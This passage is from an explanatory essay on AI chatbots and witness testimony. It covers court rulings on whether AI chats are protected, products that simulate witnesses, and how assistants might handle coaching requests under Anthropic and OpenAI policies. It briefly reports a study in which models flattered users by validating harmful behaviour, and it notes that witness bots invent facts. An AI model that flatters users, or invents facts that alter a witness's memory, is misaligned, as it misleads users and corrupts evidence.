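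In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Judge Anthony Patti refused the demand because it came too late. He added that the material had little or no relevance and that the work-product doctrine protected it anyway. He wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", so Warner had not disclosed anything to an adversary by using one. He also refused to give Warner the company's internal investigation reports, and observed that each side was trying to read the other's thoughts while hiding its own.

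*Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), a Colorado employment case decided in March, has the fullest reasoning. Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell relied on the text of Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which protects material prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative". Archie Morgan was a party, so the rule covered his preparation even though he had no lawyer. She also pointed out that nearly all electronic communication passes through a company's servers, and doubted that having a Gmail account means giving up all privacy.

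But Morgan still had to name the AI tool he had used with V2X's confidential documents. He hadn't explained how the name would reveal his strategy, and V2X had a good reason to ask where its documents had gone. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on it, restricts sharing and allows deletion. She acknowledged that this rule excludes most free or cheap tools and is harder on people without lawyers.

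A Texas court went further in June by protecting the chats of someone whose side had lawyers. Kris Tate, a company principal who is not a lawyer, had used ChatGPT to think through the company's dispute with Legacy Automotive Capital. Judge Grant Dorfman read the chats privately and decided that most were work product. He ordered the company to hand over some pages that did not qualify, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. He also ordered it to disclose any material from the other side's document production that Tate had given to ChatGPT. The ruling in *Tate Group v. Legacy* is only a brief entry in the court's record, not a final judgment, so The Texas Lawbook treats it as a signal of how the court thinks.

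A day later, in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a New York judge considered a subpoena to OpenAI itself. John Recchio was defending a business lawsuit without a lawyer, and his opponents wanted his ChatGPT prompts and the replies. Justice Rhonda Fischer found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and cancelled the subpoena. New York's protection is conditional, like the federal one, and covers only material prepared solely in anticipation of litigation. Somebody who also used the same conversation to run the business might therefore lose the protection.

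### Why the judges disagree

The Texas Lawbook attributes the opposite results to the two courts' different work-product rules, which is the best explanation. The Texas rule expressly protects what a party prepares, while Rakoff relied on appeals court decisions that emphasised the lawyer's role. Having a lawyer doesn't explain the split, since both Heppner and Tate's company had one.

Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case, which the civil rule did not govern. This distinction is less secure than it looks, because Rakoff also disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a civil decision that had protected a party's own preparation. A civil litigant in Manhattan could therefore still face the same reasoning. The result could depend on the judge. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that a magistrate judge in the same court had reached the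 opposite conclusion on work product in a civil case, *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery*. The text of the civil rule supports the magistrate judge's conclusion, because it would hardly mention a "party" if it protected only lawyers' work.

Her other distinction is stronger. Heppner acted separately from his lawyers, whereas a person without a lawyer acts as their own advocate. Protecting the advocate's thinking therefore means protecting that person's notes.

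In *Heppner*, Rakoff discussed Anthropic's privacy policy when he addressed attorney-client privilege. He found that work-product protection had never applied, so he did not have to decide whether typing into Claude would have ended it. Foley & Lardner is therefore wrong that *Heppner* treats sharing material with AI as giving up that protection. Better privacy terms alone would not have saved Heppner's privilege claim, because Claude would still not have been his attorney. The National Law Review, however, argues that changing either those terms or the lack of direction from a lawyer would change the analysis.

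Commentators also disagree about whether a chatbot is the other party to a conversation. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that builds AI for courts, argued in April that it isn't and that *Heppner* therefore gets privilege wrong. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling by arguing that a chatbot does fill that role. The question matters less for work product, because sharing material even with a human doesn't usually end the protection unless that person is an adversary or likely to tell one.

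According to New England Biz Law Update (2026), courts considering self-represented litigants were reaching the same conclusion by July 2026. No appeals court appears to have ruled on this since then. The newest decision concerns confidential documents instead of chats. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on 2 December, a defendant without a lawyer had let OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, read files on his computer. He argued that he had never uploaded anything, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. The magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access was enough to violate the protective order, because the defendant had not first certified the required safeguards. A party who lets an AI agent search a case folder for likely cross-examination questions could make the same mistake.

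### Reading a chat before testifying

None of these disputes was about practising testimony. *Assini* came closest, because the subpoena covered prompts used to draft "sworn statements". Fischer cancelled it without treating those prompts separately. *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, suggests that courts protect AI used privately to think through a case, but not AI used to produce the evidence. Fischer's decision doesn't fit that distinction well, because a sworn statement is evidence.

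Rule 612 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also applies when a witness uses a writing to refresh her memory. If she uses it while testifying, the opponent may inspect it, question her about it and show the relevant parts to the jury. If she used it before testifying, the opponent gets these rights only if the judge decides that justice requires it. The judge reads the document privately and removes unrelated parts.

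In Texas criminal cases, the opponent is entitled to the writing even if the witness looked at it only before testifying, and the judge does not have to find that justice requires it. Texas civil cases follow the federal approach.

Suppose the cyclist is suing without a lawyer. In March he dictates his memory of the crash to a chatbot, which turns it into a one-page summary, and he reads the summary the night before he testifies in October. The van driver's lawyer asks what he looked at to prepare. The summary is a writing that he used to refresh his memory in order to testify. He has a reasonable work-product claim, but using the summary this way gives the judge a good reason to order him to produce it.

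The rule applies less clearly to a practice session. If the chatbot asked him twenty questions and he answered from memory, he could argue that the rule doesn't apply because he was rehearsing and did not consult a record. The van driver's lawyer could reply that the witness read a question on a screen, such as "Did you see the red light?", and that it prompted a memory. The reply is stronger if the witness reread the transcript, and stronger still if the transcript contained suggested answers. If he practised aloud and never looked at the transcript, it is hard to say that he used a writing.

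The text of the rule therefore leaves a gap. It gives an opponent a stronger claim to a document that helped the witness recover a true memory than to a conversation that may have given him a false one. A judge deciding whether "justice requires" production should count the possibility that the conversation contaminated the witness's memory as a reason to order it.

Judges disagree about how far Rule 612 overrides work product. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), a federal appeals court protected a lawyer's selection of documents for preparing a witness. The court expected the questioner to ask about a particular subject first, then ask which documents had informed the answer. So the van driver's lawyer would do better to ask, "What did you read about the light?" than to demand every chat since March.

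The lawyer could also argue substantial need without using Rule 612. If the cyclist typed "I think it was red" in March and is certain in October, a new interview can't recreate the March answer. Under the federal civil rule, judges must give special protection to the mental impressions of a lawyer or other representative. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that a party's own impressions receive only ordinary protection, so an early description of the crash is easier to obtain than a lawyer's notes about it.

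Dorfman's method suits this problem. A judge can read the conversation privately, release the passages in which the cyclist describes the crash, and hold back those in which he plans his arguments. The cyclist can make this easier by describing the crash and planning his arguments in separate conversations. He shouldn't delete either one, because a party who expects litigation has to preserve relevant evidence and a judge can penalise him for destroying it. Neither protection applies when somebody uses the help to commit a crime or fraud, so neither covers a chat in which he plans to lie.

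### The witness who is not a party

The shop worker's chats have less protection than the cyclist's, although she has less at stake. Rule 26(b)(3) protects what a party or its representative prepares, and she is neither. When she practises with a chatbot on her own, she is not preparing the cyclist's case for him. She has no lawyer, so the chat isn't privileged either. The van driver's lawyer can subpoena it, much as they could a diary entry about the crash.

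She can still object that the request is irrelevant, too broad or too burdensome. A judge would probably not make her hand over her whole account history when only two conversations concern the accident. But she has to know that she can object, and she has to do it before the deadline. The cyclist's lawyer may help her but doesn't represent her.

The witness's practice session is easier to protect if the cyclist's lawyer gives her the tool. The cyclist can then argue more convincingly that the session was prepared *for* a party and assert work product over it. The work product claim is less convincing for her own description of the light than for the lawyer's instructions to the tool. Rule 612 still applies if she rereads the session before testifying.

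Oddly, the law gives the most protection to the chats of people with the strongest motive to shape their evidence, and the least to those of a bystander. This is because work product protects the preparation of a case, and a bystander has no case to prepare. Disclosure could still embarrass a witness by revealing other things she typed, such as her health worries about standing up in court, so judges should limit any disclosure order to what she wrote, read and practised about the events.

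In a criminal case, investigators may not need to subpoena the witness. They found Heppner's documents in a search, and the documents in *R v FGD* came from a download of the complainant's phone.

### Experts

An expert witness has to explain how she reached her opinion, so her prompts are easier for the other side to obtain. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, an environmental group sued over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve". Her research assistant had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the documents she should read from a large collection.

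In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts that its expert or her team had used to produce her report. This appears to have been the first federal decision of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). The group had objected that the prompts did not exist, that an agreement between the parties protected them from disclosure, and that Shell had asked for them too late and without a formal request (Arnold & Porter, *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26*, 2026).

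District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November and gave the group until 18 December to comply. The magistrate judge had treated the prompts as part of the expert's method. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), Oliver held that they were also part of "the basis" for her opinions, which an expert's report must disclose in any event. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts, so experts who use AI would be wise to save every prompt from the start.

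The reasoning is persuasive, because a prompt that filtered out the documents harmful to one side would undermine the whole opinion. It does not extend easily to the shop worker, who isn't required to file a report explaining the basis for her memory. The order also concerns only prompts used in producing the report, so it does not cover an expert who finishes her report and then uses a chatbot to practise for cross-examination.

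### England

English law has two privileges that roughly match the American protections. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, so chats with a chatbot fall outside it for the same reason as in *Heppner*. Litigation privilege covers confidential communications and documents whose dominant purpose is litigation that has begun or is reasonably in prospect. It can include a litigant's communications with third parties, and a person without a lawyer can claim it. Unlike American work product protection, it still applies when the opponent badly needs the material.

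Litigation privilege therefore fits a party's preparation with AI fairly well, provided the conversation is confidential. Courts have largely not tested whether a conversation with a public chatbot meets that condition. Chambers' *AI Is New, Privilege Is Not* covers several American decisions but only one from the UK.

If a damaging chat isn't privileged, the English rules can expose it even if the opponent never asks for it. A party giving standard disclosure in a civil case has to reveal the existence of documents that harm its own case or help another party's. That would include a chat in which the cyclist typed "I didn't really see the light".

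The shop worker would not normally have to disclose anything without being asked. But a court can order someone outside the case to produce documents if the documents are likely to help the party asking for them or harm another party's case, and if the order is necessary to decide the case fairly or save costs. She probably couldn't claim litigation privilege over practice she did for her own reassurance, because the litigation is not hers.

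The table gives the likely position for common combinations of user and tool. The American entries concern civil cases unless stated otherwise.

| User | Tool | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| American party without a lawyer | Public chatbot | Usually work product, which substantial need or Rule 612 may overcome |
| American party with a lawyer, acting alone | Public chatbot | Disputed: mostly protected in *Tate*, while *Heppner*, a criminal case, went the other way |
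| American party using AI at a lawyer's direction | Tool with confidentiality terms | The strongest claim to both protections, though courts have barely tested it |
| American witness who is not a party, acting alone | Any chatbot | Probably none, apart from limits on irrelevant or burdensome requests |
| American witness who is not a party | Practice tool from a party's lawyer | Possibly that party's work product, subject to Rule 612 |
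| American expert preparing a report | Any AI used to select or analyse material | Probably none for the prompts |
| English party | Public chatbot | Litigation privilege if litigation is the dominant purpose and the chat counts as confidential |
| English witness who is not a party, acting alone | Any chatbot | Probably no privilege, but a court must order production |

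## How should an AI system respond to requests for help with testimony?

An AI system can explain procedure to anyone, and in an American case it can ask a witness practice questions about the real events. It should not write her answers in either country. These limits matter most for tools that question witnesses, but many new products instead simulate a witness so that a lawyer can practise.

### When the AI plays the witness

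Freshfields' *The virtual witness stand* (2025), a blog post from an international law firm, describes "witness bots" for arbitration hearings. Lawyers upload witness statements, expert reports and transcripts, and the bot plays the witness. A lawyer asks questions aloud, and the bot answers in speech and text almost at once. The team can also tell the bot to give wrong answers, to see whether the questioner catches them.

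The training company AltaClaro and the transcription company Verbit launched DepoSim in February 2026. It simulates a deposition with an AI witness, an opposing lawyer and a court reporter, then gives the user feedback based on a rubric (LawSites' *AltaClaro and Verbit Launch DepoSim, an AI-Powered Deposition Simulator for Litigators*, 2026). The user can choose a hostile, evasive, talkative or reserved witness (Ynetnews' *New AI platform lets attorneys practice depositions with virtual witnesses*). In May, the employment law firm Littler began rolling it out across the firm (Legal IT Insider's *Littler rolls out DepoSim after partnering on employment law capability*). Stanford CodeX's *ZenWitness*, an entry in a directory of legal technology companies, describes a similar simulator from a company founded in New York in 2025.

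Lawyers are the ones who practise with DepoSim, though the marketing language can be confusing. Legal IT Insider's *AltaClaro and Verbit launch DepoSim for simulated deposition training* (2026) describes the product as cutting the cost of helping to "prepare witnesses for trial". If the van driver's lawyer spends an evening cross-examining a bot based on the shop worker's statement, the shop worker will face better questions, but the exercise will not alter her memory.

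A bot can still affect a real witness indirectly. Suppose the cyclist's lawyer practises with a bot playing the shop worker, and it says it looked up when it heard the van's brakes, which the shop worker never said. Freshfields warns that such bots sometimes invent facts and recommends that lawyers who know the case check the output. If the lawyer misses the error and asks the shop worker, "Did you look up when you heard the brakes?", the question suggests the invented detail to her. Lawyers should therefore check any question from a practice session against the witness's own statement.

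### When the AI critiques the witness

The coaching problem arises directly when the witness is the one practising. Nordstrom, a trial psychologist, proposes a three-stage method in *Exploring a new method of witness preparation using AI*, an article in *The Indiana Lawyer*.

The witness first records answers to the lawyer's questions about who, what, why, when and where in a quiet room, with instructions to be truthful and not to exaggerate. AI software then produces a word cloud of the main themes from the recording, looks for hesitation, frustration or uncertainty in the answers, and suggests ways to make the testimony "concise and impactful". In the last stage, the witness reads the transcript alone, discusses its strengths and weaknesses with the lawyer, who starts with praise, and takes the AI report home for further practice.

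The first stage is better than much ordinary preparation because it records an account before the lawyer or the software has commented on it. The problems start with the analysis. Suppose the shop worker pauses before saying "I think it was red". The software marks the pause as uncertainty, the report lists it as something to improve, and she practises at home until she no longer pauses. The court has then lost a sign that she wasn't sure, even though nobody suggested any words to her.

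Nordstrom tells lawyers to follow ethical rules and not to let AI replace their judgment. He also writes that the method relieves lawyers of stress because they know the witness "will perform as expected", which is a poor goal for a witness, who should report what she saw. A safer version would keep the recording, drop the analysis of tone, and give the lawyer a list of passages that were hard to follow, with no report for the witness to take home.

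Practice is less likely to corrupt an expert witness's opinion than a witness's memory of a traffic light, because the expert's opinion should rest on analysis that other people can check. But advice on sounding more persuasive could still lead an expert to claim more certainty than the analysis supports. *AI's Promising Role With Expert Testimony*, a blog post from Esquire Deposition Solutions, which sells deposition services, recommends that experts use Nordstrom's method and "AI shadowboxing", in which AI plays the opposing lawyer. It also describes a law firm that used AI to search an expert's 63 earlier depositions for statements inconsistent with the current report. Esquire sensibly suggests that experts keep a record of their AI use and confirm that they formed their opinions independently.

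### Safeguards for a practice tool

A company building a practice tool for witnesses like the shop worker could use several safeguards, but each has a drawback.

An AI tool can record a witness's account before it asks anything specific or explains the law, so that a court can compare later versions with it. Giving this account takes a few minutes and may be painful for a witness to a violent crime. The record also preserves her early mistakes, and the other side may use an honest correction against her. The comparison works only if the tool stores her exact words, because AI would have helped write a summary.

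Asking questions without supplying answers prevents the witness from learning a script. She loses very little, since she can still practise under pressure, and if she gets stuck the tool can remind her that "I don't know" is a proper answer when it is true. However, the questions can still suggest new facts to her. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting hostile questions to what she has already said. "You only *think* it was red, so you can't be sure, can you?" introduces no new facts, whereas "The van braked before the line, didn't it?" does. This limit will leave her less ready for the van driver's lawyer, who may well confront her with facts she has never heard.

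Feedback to a witness should address the clarity of her answers, not their content. The tool can ask whether "he" meant the cyclist or the driver, or point out that she answered a different question from the one asked. It shouldn't tell her that an answer hurts the cyclist's case. It also shouldn't give star ratings, because a single score combines how clear an answer was with how much it helped his case. She may therefore go to court without knowing that an honest answer badly damages his case, which is appropriate for a witness with no stake in it. The cyclist needs to know where his case is weak, but he can find out in a separate conversation about whether to settle.

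Practising on invented facts protects a witness's memory best, and an AI tool can easily write a new mock case for each session. The tool has to know something about the real case to avoid imitating it, but one line such as "I saw a road accident" is enough for it to choose a theft or a disputed invoice instead. If the witness starts talking about the real accident, the tool can stop her, explain why and make a note, as English trainers must. American witnesses give up more than English ones by practising this way, because the other side's witnesses may have rehearsed on the real facts.

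The tool should also ask which country the court is in rather than rely on the user's location, since a witness in Chicago may testify to a London court by video. It can wait to ask until a request involves the real events of the case, because explaining the oath, for example, is harmless everywhere. If the user doesn't know or doesn't answer, the safest default is to practice with an invented case, although a witness in an American court will then get less practice than the law allows.

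Witnesses' sessions are harder to keep apart on a shared account, such as a family subscription used by both the bus passenger and the sister who sat beside her. Switching off all memory would separate the sessions, but it would also prevent the tool from detecting when a witness's initial "I think" has become "definitely". Stored information should therefore be kept separately for each witness, not shared across an account or a case.

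A tool that a lawyer gives a witness can lock itself when she starts testifying. Trial dates get postponed, so someone has to keep the date in the tool current, and a complete lock would stop her from asking where to park. Locking only the material about the case avoids most of these problems. A general assistant doesn't have the trial date, but if she says something that suggests she is testifying, such as "they asked me today why I was looking up", it can ask whether she has finished giving evidence.

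The last safeguard is a complete log, including the witness's own prompts. The Court of Appeal had no such log in *R v FGD*. The opponent can demand a log, and a witness who knows this may hold back, including about how frightened she is. But without one, an honest witness cannot prove that the tool never gave her an answer. On balance, keeping a log seems right, provided that the tool tells her about it at the start and she can discuss her nerves in a separate conversation.

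These safeguards would have kept much of the kindness in the complainant's conversation in *FGD*. The introduction's opening offer to "check in with you again" suggests that the system had already been through other parts of the case with C. The system could still have advised C to have somebody nearby, but it would have left out the suggested answers and the promise to show how strong C's account was. For an English trial, it would also have replaced the 24 questions with an invented case.

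### What Anthropic's rules cover

No lawyer supervises a general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, and it was not designed for witnesses. Its behaviour depends on how its developer trained it, and the developer's usage policies limit what people may do with it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It mostly favours judgment over detailed rules. It lists "the rule of law, justice systems, and legitimate authority" among the values Claude should weigh, along with access to information and people's autonomy.

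Two passages in Claude's constitution apply well to testimony, although neither discusses it. The constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what a user requests, so an assistant that adds model answers when a witness asked only for likely questions would be more at fault than one that wrote them on request. The constitution also says that a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want changes to its substance. Similarly, a witness who asks an assistant to tidy "i think it was red" is not asking for "It was definitely red".

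Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid "empty validation" and to express no more confidence than the evidence supports. So an assistant that has heard only the tenant's side shouldn't tell her that a judge will believe her.

The constitution's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so Claude can play a hostile lawyer and make accusations it has no reason to believe. Helping a user deceive others falls under the rules on avoiding harm, which require Claude to weigh how likely and how severe the harm is. False testimony can cause an innocent person to lose their home or liberty, so a request to help with it should easily fail that test.

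Refusing too much is also a fault. Askell and Carlsmith criticise assuming users have bad intentions, being too cautious about legal questions, and giving users a watered-down version of what they wanted without telling them. So if Claude leaves out the answers a witness asked for, it should tell her so.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people and companies that use its products. The latest version took effect on 12 November, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). None of the policy's universal prohibitions mentions testimony, but one forbids using Claude to break the law, which would cover perjury and witness tampering.

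A separate part of the policy requires anyone who uses Claude to advise an individual on a specific legal matter, or to prepare a legal document for that person to sign, to have a qualified person review the work first and to disclose that AI was involved. A company whose tool drafts the shop worker's witness statement would apparently need to do both. It is less clear that practice questions count as advice. The rule also fits awkwardly when she asks Claude directly, because there is no business to arrange the review.

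Nordstrom's analysis of tone might violate another prohibition, which covers systems that infer a person's emotions for anything except medical or safety reasons. The same part of the policy exempts analysis that people have agreed to. A law firm using Claude for this would want the witness's real consent, but she may find it hard to refuse the lawyer who is calling her to testify.

### What OpenAI's rules cover

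OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, don't mention testimony, but they prohibit using its services for illicit activities or deceit. They also prohibit offering others an AI tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that ChatGPT still gave legal advice on request after OpenAI changed its wording on professional advice in October 2025. A tenant, for example, can still ask it about her own case. Some lawyers had celebrated the change because they mistook it for a ban on legal advice.

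*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026 so that models could use better judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That favours asking a witness questions over writing her answers.

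The revision also adds guidance on how a model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a user wants. This could help a model detect changes in a witness's version of events, but if people share an account, a stored memory may come from a different witness.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. "Help me prepare my answers for court" would be a good harder example, because the user could want either practice or a script.

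According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the earlier February 2025 Spec included a rule against facilitating or encouraging illicit behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported that it also called for models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. If Mowshowitz is right about how little has changed, both ideas probably remain in some form.

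### Do the models follow these rules?

AI models don't necessarily behave as their developers say they should, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always match its constitution. At OpenAI, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole. A good overall score would be weak evidence of how a model responds when a witness asks for help with testimony.

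There is some evidence that AI models flatter their users. A blog post, *OpenAI Just Wrote the Constitution for Every AI That Will Ever Exist*, briefly mentions a study in *Science* in which ChatGPT, Claude and nine other models validated harmful user behaviour nearly half the time. This report is second-hand and concerns users' behaviour rather than their memories. A model that readily approves of a witness's conduct might also readily approve of her account, but the study as described does not show that.

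It is unclear whether anyone has tested models on requests about testimony. Researchers could easily do so by giving each model the shop worker's hesitant account, asking for help preparing, and counting how often the reply supplied an answer, introduced a new fact, praised the account or dropped her "I think". They could then add that the case is in England and see whether the replies changed. Long conversations would need a separate test, because a model that avoids coaching in its first reply may still write a script for the witness later on.

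### Judging a request by what it asks for

An assistant usually can't tell whether a witness is honest. For such cases, Anthropic recommends imagining that 1,000 people sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them.

Suppose a thousand people ask an AI system, "What will their lawyer ask me, and how should I answer?" Most are probably honest people who are nervous about court, and a few intend to lie. Explaining how cross-examination works, and that a witness may disagree with a leading question, helps nearly all of them and gives the liars little they couldn't find on a court website. Writing their answers for them is more harmful, because it gives a liar a better story and may replace an honest witness's memory with the assistant's wording. The assistant can therefore decide how to respond by looking at what the message asks it to produce, without working out who is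 lying.

The wording of a request is a poor guide to whether the user plans to lie. Many people who type "Help me get my story straight" want to put events in order, even though the phrase sounds like a confession. The assistant can ask them what happened first. An experienced liar will phrase the request more carefully. A warning about perjury would upset honest users, and dishonest ones would learn to reword their requests.

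A user's stated intention to lie should change how the assistant responds. Anthropic gives the example that Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it. If the shop worker types "I didn't see the light, but I need to say it was red", the assistant should refuse and offer to help her explain what she did see. It can still tell her what an oath is, but it should no longer give her practice questions about the light, even if she says she was joking, because practice would now make a lie more convincing.

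Some people will make an improper request in small steps. A user might ask the assistant to shorten a sentence, then to remove "I think", and then to add a detail about when the light changed. Each edit looks minor, so the assistant should compare the latest version with the first one, not just the previous one.

Claims about who is asking deserve some weight, but not much. A user who says she is the cyclist's lawyer may be telling the truth, and a lawyer in either country can properly use a list of cross-examination questions to plan a case. But if she wants answers for the witness to memorise, her job shouldn't change the response. The answers would affect the witness in the same way whoever requested them, and if the user is really the witness, the assistant would have scripted her testimony.

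The restriction on suggesting words is narrow. In an American case, the assistant can still make a clumsy sentence clearer if it uses only what the witness has already said and shows her each change. The best objection is that American law lets a lawyer suggest words to a truthful witness, so refusing the same help to an adult without a lawyer can seem paternalistic. But the van driver also has an interest in the testimony, and he never agreed to let software compose it.

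In England, the assistant should warn an honest witness that rehearsing her evidence could make the court trust it less. Even if she insists on practising with her real case, the assistant should use only an invented one, because the English rule against rehearsing evidence protects the other party as well as her.

### Eight requests

In the table, the user is an ordinary witness unless a lawyer is mentioned. The suggested responses are more cautious than American law requires.

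| Request | American case | English case |
|---|---|---|
| "What happens in cross-examination?" | Explain it fully | Explain it fully |
| "Practise with me on a made-up case." | Do it, including hostile questions | Do it with facts unlike the real ones, and mention that judges discourage witnesses from preparing with AI |
| "Be the van driver's lawyer and question me about the crash." | Record her account first, then ask questions without suggesting answers | Explain that the courts treat this as coaching, and offer a made-up case |
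| "Give me their likely questions and the best answers." | Give questions based on her own account, and explain why the answers must be hers | Explain how questioning works, but give no list of questions and no answers |
| "Make 'I think it was red' sound more confident." | Decline, ask how sure she is, and keep any doubt she has | Decline, and suggest she tell the lawyer taking her statement how sure she is |
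| "Turn my notes into a statement." | Put the notes in order, keep her words and mark every change | Offer to transcribe her dictation unchanged, and leave the drafting to her or the lawyer |
| "I'm halfway through testifying. What should I have said about the light?" | Suggest nothing, and tell her to ask the court what she may discuss | The same |
| "Make our three statements match." | Decline; for a lawyer, list the differences without resolving them | The same, and advise a witness who has seen the other statements to tell the lawyer |

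The assistant's reply will probably disappoint the most people when they ask for likely questions and the best answers, so its wording matters. In an American case, the assistant could write, "I'll ask the questions one at a time, but I won't suggest answers, because you might end up remembering my words instead of what you saw." This explains the refusal without accusing the witness of anything, and the assistant can then immediately ask an open question about where she was standing.
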